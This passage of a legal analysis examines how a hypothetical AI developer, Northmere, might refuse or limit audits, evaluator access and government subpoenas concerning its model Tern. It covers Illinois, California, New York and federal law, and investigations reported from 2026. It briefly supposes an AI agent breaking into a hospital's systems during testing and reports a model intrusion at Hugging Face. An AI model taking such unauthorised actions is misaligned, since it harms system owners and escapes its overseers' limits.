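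The disagreement matters less for incidents, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them, and the auditor checks whether the developer follows its framework. Northmere could probably refuse to show the auditor its whistleblower files, but withholding its records of how it handled an incident would be riskier.

### Hiring no auditor

The Act's penalty clause expressly covers a developer that fails to have an audit. Only the attorney general can sue. The court can impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity.

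The Act does not explain how to count violations. On the most natural reading, each missed annual audit is one violation, so a company that skipped the audits for 2028, 2029 and 2030 would owe at most $7 million. The attorney general might also claim violations for failing to publish a report and send it to the state, but Northmere would have a good defense, because those duties begin only when the developer receives a report. It is also unclear whether the higher limit applies to a second violation in the same lawsuit, or only after a court has found a first one.

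For a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, it is 0.015%. The EU could fine the larger company up to 3% of its annual revenue for refusing access to a model, which is 200 times as much.

A company concerned only with money might therefore prefer the penalty to the audit. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and that their findings could serve as evidence in enforcement actions or lawsuits. But customers and investors would notice a missing report, and openly ignoring a state law would hurt the company's chances of winning government contracts.

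A penalty also doesn't produce an audit, so it matters whether a judge could order one. The Act doesn't provide for injunctions. The attorney general could point to section 30, which preserves remedies under existing law, and ask a court to use its general power to order compliance. The small penalty would help show that money alone was inadequate. Northmere would reply that the legislature chose penalties as the remedy, and that section 30 preserves existing remedies without creating new ones. Both arguments are reasonable, and no court has ruled on them because the duty has not yet begun.

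The attorney general would have a firmer basis for stopping a false claim about an audit, because the state's Consumer Fraud and Deceptive Business Practices Act authorises injunctions against deceptive business practices. But an order to withdraw the claim would not require Northmere to hire an auditor.

The legislature gave stronger protection to the duty to file a disclosure statement. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has paid a fee and filed a current statement identifying its owners and contacts. After notice and a hearing, the state agency can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day without a statement. Refusing its audit would therefore not make Northmere's operation unlawful, but failing to file the statement would.

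### Withholding material from the auditor

Northmere might instead hire an auditor and refuse to show it the transcripts of Tern's safety tests. This would breach the duty to give access if the auditor reasonably needed the transcripts, but the penalty clause does not list that breach. The attorney general would have to argue that an audit without essential evidence is not an audit "as required by subsection (d)", which contains the right of access. The argument would be strong if Northmere had withheld all its test records and much weaker if it had withheld only one folder. Judges often read penalty clauses narrowly, so a company would have a fair chance of avoiding a penalty for a minor refusal.

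The auditor can respond sooner than the attorney general. The right of access is in section 10, so a serious refusal is a deviation that the auditor must describe in its report, along with the developer's reasons. The Act also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". In financial auditing, an auditor who cannot get enough evidence must qualify its opinion or decline to give one. If auditors of AI companies adopt the same practice, Northmere would have to publish a report in which its auditor says it could not confirm compliance.

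The lead auditor could also refuse to sign. Northmere would then have no valid report and could face the penalty for having no audit. But the auditor might lose Northmere as a client, since Northmere decides whom to hire the following year.

Security rules create a harder problem. The Illinois Act lets the developer make the auditor read documents on its premises, and restrict note-taking and copying, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. Suppose Northmere gave two auditors two days in its office to read 40,000 pages of transcripts without taking notes. The Act permits on-site reading and restrictions on notes, but combined with the time limit they would make a proper review impossible. Unlike the EU's implementing regulation, the Act does not expressly forbid such obstacles. A court could still reach a similar result by holding that security rules cannot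 cancel the right to necessary materials.

The Act gives the auditor no right to sue for access and no duty to alert the state, and a confidentiality agreement could discourage it from alerting the state voluntarily. Northmere's own safety staff are better placed to do so, because the Act protects employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a suspected violation. One of them could report the missing transcripts, and the attorney general could then investigate, for instance with an investigative subpoena.

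### Redacting the report

Northmere could also show the auditor everything and then black out most of the report. The Act allows redactions that are "necessary" to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as those concerns permit. Northmere could properly redact the auditor's explanation of how to defeat Tern's filters, but embarrassment alone would not justify redacting a finding that staff had skipped a required test.

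The penalty clause covers developers that fail to publish or transmit a "compliant document", and an excessively redacted report is not one. Under the law as written, excessive redaction is therefore easier to punish than withholding material from the auditor. The attorney general might count two violations, one for the copy on Northmere's website and one for the copy it sent to the state.

It would be hard to prove that the redactions were unnecessary. DLA Piper points out that the Act gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted report, and the Act lets the attorney general request the report only "with redactions". The attorney general may therefore see no more than any visitor to Northmere's website, and would have to judge the redactions largely from the company's description of them.

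Yet the Act exempts from public-records requests any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the agency or the attorney general. The legislature evidently expected the state to hold such reports sometimes, but it did not provide a way to get them. A developer might hand one over voluntarily. Otherwise the attorney general would have to use general powers, such as an investigative subpoena, or request the report during a lawsuit over the redactions, where a judge could first read it privately.

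Northmere could argue that the specific rule about redacted copies limits those general powers, but the attorney general has the better argument. The rule describes what a developer must routinely send, and section 30 preserves the state's rights under other laws. The duty to keep an unredacted copy would also make less sense if no official could ever see it. A further weakness is that the penalty clause does not mention a developer that fails to keep the copy.

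### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act share most of the Illinois law's structure but do not require an audit. The table is based on Latham & Watkins' comparison.

| | Illinois | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Annual independent audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
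| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Accounts of New York's thresholds differ. Levi and colleagues report that the state's law covers only models that cost more than $100 million to train and sets a higher bar for catastrophic harm. That description probably reflects the law before New York amended it in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which discusses the amended version, treats the three states' definitions as nearly identical.

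A refusal can still break the law in California or New York if it breaks the developer's own promise. Both states require large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If Northmere had promised in its framework to give independent testers 20 business days with every new model, its offer of five days would be a violation. If it had promised only to "consult external experts where appropriate", the same offer would probably be lawful. This gives companies a reason to promise little. Companies have the same incentive in Illinois, where the auditor would check Northmere's conduct against its own framework.

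California passed two more laws on the subject in 2026. SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI systems and models. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes a voluntary scheme under the state's Government Operations Agency. The scheme sets requirements for the organisations' expertise, methods and independence, and provides for working groups to help identify safety standards. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and AB 1405 the same day.

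These laws govern who may carry out an audit and to what standard, but they do not require a frontier developer to have one. Northmere could therefore ignore every organisation that California recognises without breaking SB 813. The laws could still make a refusal harder to defend in public, because a company could no longer say that no credible auditor was available. They might also ease the shortage of auditors that Latham & Watkins expects in Illinois, although Illinois will apply its own tests of competence and independence.

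California does require operators of companion chatbots to have independent child-safety audits under SB 1119, which Newsom signed a day later, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. That law could apply to Northmere if it ran such a chatbot, but a child-safety audit would reveal little about whether Tern could help with a cyberattack.

### Federal law and preemption

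No federal statute requires a frontier developer to let anyone evaluate its models. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* reported after the November 2026 elections that the US still had no comprehensive federal framework for AI. The White House Accord includes a promise of external audits, but the accord is voluntary.

The most relevant federal proposal is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft released by two members of Congress. According to DLA Piper, it would require the federal government to license and oversee independent verification organisations, and require large frontier developers to hire them for audits. An organisation that approved a company without seeing the necessary evidence might lose its licence, a safeguard that Illinois lacks. The draft has no legal force. Its sponsors would have to introduce it as a bill in the Congress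 that meets in January 2027, and both chambers would have to pass it.

A federal law could also preempt, or displace, the state laws. Congress has so far declined to do this for AI in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its Act despite the administration's strong opposition. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, because preemption normally requires a federal statute or an agency rule made under one.

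Without such a law, a challenger could argue that Illinois places an unconstitutional burden on trade between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Most of the affected farms were in other states, but the Court held that effects outside California did not by themselves make the law invalid. Northmere would therefore need to show more than a change in its California operations caused by an Illinois law.

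Pritzker has asked Congress to build on the state laws without overriding them. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state house, told Capitol News Illinois that he would prefer strong federal rules to 50 different state laws. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, also wants federal legislation because it fears conflicting state laws would be costly, especially for start-ups. That concern seems to apply more to AI laws in general than to these three, which were written to resemble each other.

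The Illinois Act lets a developer declare that it will follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the state agency has designated it as equivalent. California and New York have similar provisions, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that only Illinois requires the federal standard to include independent audits at least as rigorous as its own. A federal law that required only published safety reports would not meet that condition, so it would end the Illinois audit requirement only if Congress also preempted the state's law.

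## How do US authorities enforce a demand for records or model access?

US authorities can fairly easily compel a developer to hand over test results it already has, but most of them probably cannot compel it to let investigators test a model. They usually demand records with an investigative subpoena. The Illinois attorney general would also need one to see an unredacted audit report. A developer that refuses a subpoena usually faces no penalty until a judge orders it to comply, but judges seldom refuse to issue that order.

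### From subpoena to contempt

Suppose an agent running on Tern breaks into a hospital's computers during one of Northmere's internal tests, and the FTC opens a consumer protection investigation. Its staff draft a civil investigative demand for the test records. Under the FTC Act, the Commission must first pass a resolution authorising the investigation, and a commissioner must sign the demand. The Commission passed a ten-year resolution covering AI products in November 2023, so the staff might not need a new one. The demand must state the conduct under investigation and the law that may apply, describe the material clearly enough for Northmere to identify it, and give Northmere a reasonable time to respond.

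Northmere's lawyers must then meet the FTC's staff, normally within 14 days. The two sides typically negotiate dates, search terms and whose files to search, and most disputes are settled at this stage. If they cannot agree, Northmere can petition the Commission to limit or quash the demand, usually within 20 days of receiving it. The petition suspends the deadline for the disputed parts, but Northmere must still supply the rest. The Commission rarely overrules its own demands. It also publishes these petitions, which deters companies that want to keep an investigation quiet.

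If Northmere loses and still refuses, the FTC can ask a federal district court to enforce the demand. The judge usually orders the company to explain why it should not comply, then decides from written statements and perhaps a short hearing. The judge does not decide whether Northmere broke consumer law. If Northmere disobeys an order to comply, the FTC can ask the judge to hold it in contempt. The judge can then fine the company for each day of delay and jail individuals who defy an order addressed to them.

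State cases follow a similar course. New York's attorney general subpoenaed Donald Trump in December 2021, during an investigation of his company's finances. A judge ordered him to comply in February 2022, then held him in contempt in April for not producing documents and fined him $10,000 a day. He eventually paid $110,000. The fines began almost five months after the subpoena, and many cases take longer. In March 2020 the FTC sent a demand to Match Group, which owns the dating service OkCupid, about whether OkCupid had shared users' photos with an AI company. The FTC did not ask a court to enforce the demand until May 2022. Northmere could release Tern long before a judge fined it for withholding the test records.

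The delay is partly a constitutional safeguard. In *ICC v. Brimson* (1894), the Supreme Court held that Congress could ask judges to enforce a federal commission's demands for evidence, but could not let the commission itself fine or imprison people who refused. A company that receives a demand can therefore take its objections to a judge before it risks punishment. This protection covers only open refusal, and destroying records to obstruct the investigation is a crime whether or not a judge has ordered the company to produce them.

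### The test a judge applies

The Supreme Court set out a lenient test for enforcing agency subpoenas in three cases between 1943 and 1950. In *Endicott Johnson v. Perkins* (1943), the Secretary of Labor subpoenaed payroll records from a shoe company that held government contracts. The company argued that the law on such contracts did not cover the factories in question. The Court held that the Secretary could investigate that question herself. The trial judge should have enforced the subpoena because the evidence was not "plainly incompetent or irrelevant to any lawful purpose" of the Secretary.

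In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), newspaper publishers refused to show their records to the federal wages regulator, arguing among other things that he had no reason to suspect them of breaking the law. The Supreme Court held that he did not need such a reason. It was enough that Congress had authorised the investigation, the records were relevant and the demand was not unreasonably broad.

In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an FTC order requiring salt producers to report how they were obeying an earlier court decree against them. The Court wrote that an agency may investigate "even just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. *United States v. Powell* (1964), a tax case, added that the agency must follow the required procedure and must not already have the information.

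A judge will normally enforce a demand that has a lawful purpose, seeks relevant material, is not too vague or burdensome, and follows the required procedure. A burden must be severe to block enforcement. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), a federal appeals court asked whether compliance would unduly disrupt or seriously hinder a company's normal operations. A large developer could not meet that standard just by showing that a demand is 50 pages long.

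Northmere might argue that consumer law does not cover Tern because no consumer has used it. Under *Endicott Johnson*, that argument would probably have to wait until the FTC accused the company of a violation. Northmere would have a stronger objection to a request for "all data relating to Tern", which could cover every document used to train it, but the judge would still be more likely to narrow that request than reject it.

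### The main tools

The civil investigative demand is the only compulsory tool the FTC uses when it investigates unfair or deceptive practices. Under 15 U.S.C. § 57b-1, a demand can require documents, tangible things, written reports or answers to questions, and testimony.

The FTC uses orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act to study a whole industry. The orders require companies to file special reports or answer specific questions, and the FTC does not need to suspect wrongdoing to issue them. In September 2025 it sent orders about companion chatbots to seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, and asked how they tested for harm to children. In October 2026 it sent orders about personalised prices and pay to nine companies. According to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*, the nine companies had 45 days to answer and had to confer with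 the FTC at 14 days.

A recipient can petition to limit or quash a 6(b) order, much as it can with a civil investigative demand. But Legal 500's *FTC's Section 6(b) Orders On Personalized Pricing And Pay* (2026) notes that daily penalties can begin 30 days after a default, so the company may owe money for days before any judge ordered it to comply. The government still has to sue to collect. Inflation adjustments have raised the penalty from $100 a day to several hundred dollars. At $1,000 a day, more than the current rate, a year's refusal would cost Northmere $365,000.

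Sections 11180 to 11191 of California's Government Code allow the state's attorney general to subpoena writings, tangible things and testimony, inspect and copy what he subpoenas, and send written questions. If a company refuses, he can ask a state court to order compliance, and disobeying that order is contempt. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court applied essentially the same lenient test as the federal courts.

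Section 705 of the Defense Production Act has the broadest wording. The Act, a Korean War law, lets the president direct industry for national defence. Section 705 supports that authority with powers to obtain information, require reports and inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property". Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The government can prosecute without first getting a court order to comply, though it would have to persuade a criminal court to convict.

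President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act in October 2023 to order developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had completed a permanent reporting rule, so the courts never decided whether the Act allowed such a reporting requirement. A demand under section 705 must be necessary or appropriate for administering or enforcing the Act. A survey of models on which military suppliers depend would probably qualify, but an investigation of misleading advertisements would not. Congress also renews the Act for limited periods, so the government would have to show that the power was still in force.

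### Do these powers include testing a live model?

The three Supreme Court cases concerned payroll records, business records and written reports. They show how broad a demand for information may be, but do not settle whether an investigator can require a company to run an experiment. No US court is known to have decided that question for an AI model. Only the first row of the table applies settled law, and the other rows are inferences from the wording of each power.

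| What the authority wants | FTC civil investigative demand | FTC 6(b) order | California subpoena | Section 705 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing test results | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a purpose under the Act |
| A copy of the weights | Probably | Doubtful | Probably | Arguable |
| Written answers that need a new test | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
| Interactive access | Doubtful | No | Doubtful | Arguable |

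Existing results include any transcripts Northmere kept of Tern attacking simulated networks, as well as its safety report. Those transcripts are records, just as emails are. The FTC already takes a broad view of what counts as a document. According to National Law Review, its October orders cover content in systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. Northmere could not plausibly deny that the transcripts are records, but it might still argue that some of the material is privileged or too dangerous to copy.

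The weights are harder to classify. They are electronic files, and the FTC's rules let it require electronic information for "inspection, copying, testing, or sampling". With a copy, the FTC could run Tern on its own computers without asking Northmere to test anything. Northmere could reply that the weights are a working product worth billions of dollars, not an ordinary record that a person can read, and that the FTC could get its answers from Northmere's test results at far less risk. The wording of the rules favours the FTC, but a judge might well let it examine the weights only on Northmere's premises. A 6(b) order is a weaker basis for demanding a copy because section 6(b) covers reports and answers, not files of numbers like the weights.

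Suppose the FTC asks in writing how often Tern attacks systems outside its test environment, and Northmere has never measured this. The FTC could point out that it may require written reports, and that the salt producers in *Morton Salt* had to write new ones. If Northmere could find the answer by rerunning an existing test overnight, that would be easier than searching a million emails.

Northmere answers that a civil investigative demand goes to someone who "may have any information" relevant to the investigation, and a company does not have the result of a test that nobody has run. A database search retrieves facts the company has already stored, but a test makes the model produce new behaviour, which may vary between runs. A judge would probably be more willing to require another run of an existing test than the design of a new one. Northmere's argument would be much stronger if its researchers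 needed weeks of work to answer the FTC's question.

The legal basis for demanding interactive access is the most doubtful. The FTC could argue that if it may demand model weights for testing, it may also demand API access, which is less intrusive. But "testing" appears in the agency's rules, while the statute provides for "inspection and copying or reproduction" of documents, and an agency cannot expand its powers by rule. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

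Congress has also granted testing powers explicitly in other statutes. Section 208 of the Clean Air Act requires car makers to "perform tests" in some circumstances and lets officials enter factories to test vehicles. A court could reasonably infer that a statute listing documents, things, reports and testimony does not grant such a power. *Oklahoma Press* also gives Northmere some support, because the Court stressed that no official had tried to enter the publishers' premises or examine their papers without a court order.

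California's attorney general would face much the same objections. His power to inspect "tangible things" might help him examine a server that holds Tern, but using the model for several weeks goes well beyond an ordinary inspection. Under section 705, the government could argue that a model is "property" and that inspecting software means running it. That argument is better than any the FTC could make, but a developer could still object that an inspection does not include altering the model through further training. The developer could also insist on a warrant before officials entered its data centre.

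Investigators may be able to test a model without winning the legal argument. They can test a released model through a customer account if the version sold to customers is enough to answer their question. For an unreleased model such as Tern, they can negotiate. Northmere might prefer to give the FTC a week of supervised testing rather than fight over a copy of the weights. An agreement could also allow testing with the model's safeguards turned off, which a judge might hesitate to order.

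### The investigations of 2026

In the known demands of 2026, US authorities sought records, answers and testimony from developers. In June, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a group of states. *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the subpoena covered advertising, personal data, children, deep learning models and sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Impact on Users Facing State AG Scrutiny* (2026) summarises the same report but does not give the number of states. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the attorneys general.

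The July break-in at Hugging Face prompted demands closer to model evaluation. In early August, Alabama and 14 other states wrote to OpenAI, telling it to preserve its records of the incident (Scripps News, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). They also demanded that it stop the tests that had led to the break-in until it could conduct them safely (Priest, 2026, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Such a letter cannot itself oblige a company to stop testing. Florida later asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing models without third-party approval (Tom's Hardware, *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*).

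Alabama announced its own subpoena on 24 August, based on the state's law against deceptive trade practices. The subpoena (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) orders OpenAI to produce "documents, records, or responses". It contains 16 requests, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, including one about any other intrusion by an OpenAI model and another about models that found or used credentials on public services. Alabama also wants the names of employees who raised safety concerns.

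One of Alabama's requests requires OpenAI to determine all the damage the hack caused, according to Scripps News. OpenAI might have to investigate what happened on other companies' systems, which goes beyond searching its own files. But it would not have to run the model again, so the request does not settle whether a state can order a new test.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI around the end of September. The California Department of Justice said the subpoena concerned cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company and its models, but gave few details of what OpenAI had to produce. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information about the Hugging Face incident, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

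The FTC is investigating several AI companies. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each, seeking documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

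These records may answer some of the FTC's questions without a live test. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Reuters in September that reviews of the logs showed AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own. The FTC can check that claim against transcripts and the testimony of the staff who ran the tests. But it would need a new test to learn whether a model would behave the same way under instructions the company had never tried.

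If a developer refuses to hand over an external evaluator's findings, the FTC can also demand them from the evaluator. The inquiry covers METR, Infobae reports, and the agency plans to send demands to other AI organisations. A confidentiality agreement with the developer would not normally excuse an evaluator from answering a government subpoena.

Investigators can also question employees. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One of them said they had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face reviews. Investigators could ask someone in that role which requests OpenAI had refused. Promising an employer secrecy generally does not excuse a witness from testifying.

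By early November, no outright refusal or enforcement proceeding over these demands was publicly known. Infobae reported on 4 November that the FTC had taken no formal action against OpenAI or Anthropic and had given no date for the testimony. Most negotiations over subpoenas are private, so some requests may still be in dispute.

Alabama has come closest to reporting a refusal. On 16 September, 23 days after the state announced the subpoena, the attorney general's chief counsel, Katherine Robertson, said that her office had been in contact with OpenAI but "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought" (Knowles 2026, *Katherine Robertson*). Companies often produce documents in stages over several months, so the missing material could have been late rather than withheld.

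## Can a developer go to a US court before the demand is enforced?

A developer that objects to an investigative subpoena usually has to wait until the government asks a judge to enforce it, and then raise its objections in that case. The wait does little harm if the developer faces no penalty in the meantime. Courts will sometimes hear a pre-enforcement challenge, in which the target sues first, if refusing already exposes the target to penalties or if the demand itself harms a constitutional right. The Supreme Court confirmed the exception for constitutional harm in April 2026, in a case about an anti-abortion group's donors.

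### Why courts make the company wait

Suppose Northmere wants a judge to cancel the FTC's demand for records of the hospital break-in. Most lawsuits against federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Section 704 of the Act allows review of "final agency action for which there is no other adequate remedy in a court", and of any action that another statute makes reviewable. A company that objects to a preliminary step can raise the objection when a court reviews the final action.

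The usual test of finality comes from *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). Ranchers and irrigation districts in Oregon challenged a Fish and Wildlife Service opinion that a federal water project threatened two species of fish. The Supreme Court held that an agency's action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and either determines rights or obligations or has legal consequences. The opinion met both requirements, because the agency running the project could lawfully harm the fish only if it followed the opinion's terms.

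A civil investigative demand is unlikely to meet either condition. It begins an inquiry, and Northmere faces no penalty until a judge orders it to comply. If the Commission had rejected Northmere's petition to quash, the company could argue that the agency had finished deciding about the demand, but the demand would still have no legal consequences of its own.

In *FTC v. Standard Oil of California* (1980), the Supreme Court turned away a company whose case had gone much further than Northmere's. The FTC had issued a formal complaint in 1973 accusing eight oil companies of unfair competition. To do so, the FTC needed "reason to believe" that the companies had broken the law. Standard Oil claimed that the agency had no such reason and had acted under political pressure during a petrol shortage. The Court held that the complaint was not final, because it showed only that the FTC thought the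 matter deserved a hearing. The Court regarded the expense and disruption of defending the case as part of the normal burden of living under government. Northmere can expect the same answer if it complains that a 50-page demand will occupy its engineers for months.

*Reisman v. Caplin* (1964) explains why a later hearing is usually good enough. The tax authorities had summoned an accounting firm's work papers, and the taxpayers' lawyers, who had hired the accountants, sued to stop the firm from handing them over. The Supreme Court dismissed the suit because the authorities had to go to a judge to enforce the summons, and the judge would hear the lawyers' objections. Nobody would face a penalty for objecting in good faith before then.

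Northmere would be in a similar position to those lawyers if the FTC demanded an outside evaluator's notes on Tern. It would normally have to wait until the FTC went to court to object, and it might never get the chance if the evaluator complied without telling it. A developer can reduce that risk with a contract term requiring the evaluator to tell it about any government demand.

Congress has sometimes given companies an earlier hearing. The recipient of a civil investigative demand from the Justice Department's Antitrust Division can ask a federal district court to modify it or set it aside, usually within 20 days. Under the FTC Act, the recipient makes that request to the Commission itself. If the Antitrust Division sent Northmere a demand because it suspected the company of agreeing with competitors to keep outside testers away, Northmere could be in court within three weeks. This difference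 weakens Northmere's position in the FTC case because it suggests that Congress meant the FTC's targets to wait.

### Orders with immediate consequences

The Supreme Court has been more willing to intervene when waiting is expensive. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), an Idaho couple had filled part of their lot with earth and rock to build a house. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said the lot contained protected wetlands and ordered the couple to restore the land and give its staff access to the site and related records. On the government's reading of the law, the couple could owe up to $75,000 for each day they disobeyed.

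The Court unanimously rejected the government's argument that the Sacketts should wait for the EPA to sue them. The order was final because it imposed a duty and the EPA had refused to reconsider it. An enforcement case was not an adequate remedy, because only the EPA could start one and the couple's potential liability would grow every day until it did.

*Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016) extended this reasoning to a decision that did not order anyone to do anything. A group of companies wanted to mine peat in Minnesota, and the Corps formally determined that the land contained waters covered by federal law. The opposite determination would have barred the government from suing the companies over the land for five years. The Court held that denying them this protection was a legal consequence. It also held that the companies did not have to mine without a permit, and risk serious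 civil and criminal penalties, before a court could review the determination.

No US agency is known to have issued an order or determination of this kind about access to a frontier model. *Hawkes* suggests that if Congress created a testing scheme, a developer could challenge a formal ruling that its model was covered, as long as the opposite ruling would have given the developer legal protection. A letter from agency staff saying that Tern "appears to require evaluation" would not be enough. An agency that wants to avoid early litigation therefore has a reason to keep its demands informal, but developers can more easily ignore informal demands.

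### Claims about the agency itself

In *Axon v. FTC* (2023), the Supreme Court allowed Axon to sue in federal district court before the FTC had finished its case against the company, because Axon claimed that the whole proceeding was unconstitutional. The FTC was challenging Axon's purchase of a competitor in a proceeding before one of the agency's own judges. Axon argued that the law protected those judges too strongly from dismissal by the president, and that the FTC could not constitutionally act as both prosecutor and judge.

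The Court held that the district court could hear Axon's claims because being subjected to an illegitimate proceeding is itself an injury that a later appeal cannot undo. It distinguished *Standard Oil*, where the company had complained about the expense of an otherwise lawful process. The Court did not decide whether Axon's claims were correct.

*Axon* probably gives Northmere little help against a demand for records. The FTC has to go to federal court to enforce the demand, so Northmere is not being forced to appear before an agency judge. Northmere might still claim that the commissioner who signed the demand held office unlawfully, but a properly appointed commissioner could then sign a new one. The claim also would not show that Tern's test results were confidential or irrelevant.

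In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city requirement that hotels show their guest records to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused faced up to six months in jail and a fine of up to $1,000. The Court held that an owner must be able to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing a penalty for refusing it.

A US law that let inspectors arrive at Northmere's data centre, demand to test Tern and fine the company on the spot would raise the same problem. A prosecution under section 705 of the Defense Production Act might too, if Northmere had no earlier chance to contest the inspection. But *Patel* does not entitle a company to choose a federal court or to sue as soon as it receives a demand. An administrative judge can provide the review, and a subpoena that only a court can enforce already meets the requirement. The Court has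 also allowed inspections without this review in a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms dealing and mining. Whether frontier AI could be treated as one of these industries is a question about the merits of the search.

### First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport

*First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) is the Supreme Court's most important recent decision on suing before a demand is enforced. First Choice is a religious nonprofit in New Jersey that counsels pregnant women and does not provide abortions or refer clients for them. In 2022 the state's attorney general, Matthew Platkin, set up a "strike force" that accused groups like First Choice of misleading the public. In 2023 his office subpoenaed 28 categories of documents from First Choice, though it had received no complaints about the group.

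Platkin subpoenaed First Choice for the names, addresses, phone numbers and employers of people who had donated since January 2021 by any means other than one webpage. He later explained that he wanted to ask a sample of donors whether First Choice had misled them about its work. He gave First Choice 30 days to comply, and the subpoena included two warnings that refusing could lead to contempt of court.

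Two days before the deadline, First Choice sued in federal court under section 1983, a law that lets people sue state officials for violating their constitutional rights. Platkin then asked a state court to enforce the subpoena. The state judge told both sides to negotiate and did not yet order First Choice to reveal any information it regarded as protected. The federal district court dismissed First Choice's lawsuit because the group had no standing, meaning no injury that entitled it to sue, until the state court ordered it to comply. A divided appeals court, the Third Circuit, agreed.

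On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that a demand for private donor information burdens the First Amendment right to associate as soon as an official makes the demand. Donors who fear exposure may stop giving, and a group under investigation may soften what it says in public. First Choice had submitted a statement from anonymous donors saying they would have been less likely to give if they had known the attorney general might learn their names.

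Platkin argued mainly that his subpoenas are "non-self-executing", so the recipient has no duty to comply until a court orders it. The Court answered that donors have to decide whether to give before they know what a judge will do. Platkin also pointed out that the subpoena exempted donations through one webpage, and later offered to limit it to donors who gave through two websites. The Court replied that a narrower demand would reduce the injury but not end it. A promise to keep the names confidential did not resolve the problem either, because the donors feared the attorney general as well as the public.

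The district court had cited lower court decisions applying *Reisman*. Gorsuch distinguished *Reisman* partly because the lawyers in it had feared only what would happen if a court enforced the summons, whereas First Choice was already losing donors' trust. The lawyers could also count on a hearing before a federal judge, while First Choice would have had to defend itself in state court. If it had lost there, it probably could not have raised the same claim in federal court. The Court has long held that people suing under section 1983 do not have to try the state courts first.

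The Court returned the case to the Third Circuit without ruling on whether the subpoena was lawful. It also did not decide whether a credible threat of enforcement would have been enough for standing without the harm to donors. Federal courts sometimes decline to hear a case while a related state case is under way, which is called abstention. Platkin had not asked for abstention, but another state might.

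### How far the decision helps an AI developer

Developers usually object to model access because of secrecy or burden. Neither objection fits *First Choice* well, and on both points Northmere resembles the lawyers in *Reisman*. If the FTC demands Tern's weights, Northmere fears that they will leak once officials have them. But they cannot leak from the FTC while the demand is still in dispute, because Northmere has not handed them over, and a judge can add safeguards before ordering it to do so. The cost of collecting millions of records also arises mainly when Northmere complies.

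Northmere might answer that the demand is already hurting it because two hospital groups have postponed their contracts. Lost business can be an injury for standing. But Northmere would still have to show why the later enforcement proceeding, also before a federal judge, would be an inadequate remedy. The Supreme Court left *Reisman* in place, and a judge could see the postponements as an ordinary consequence of being under investigation, like the expense in *Standard Oil*.

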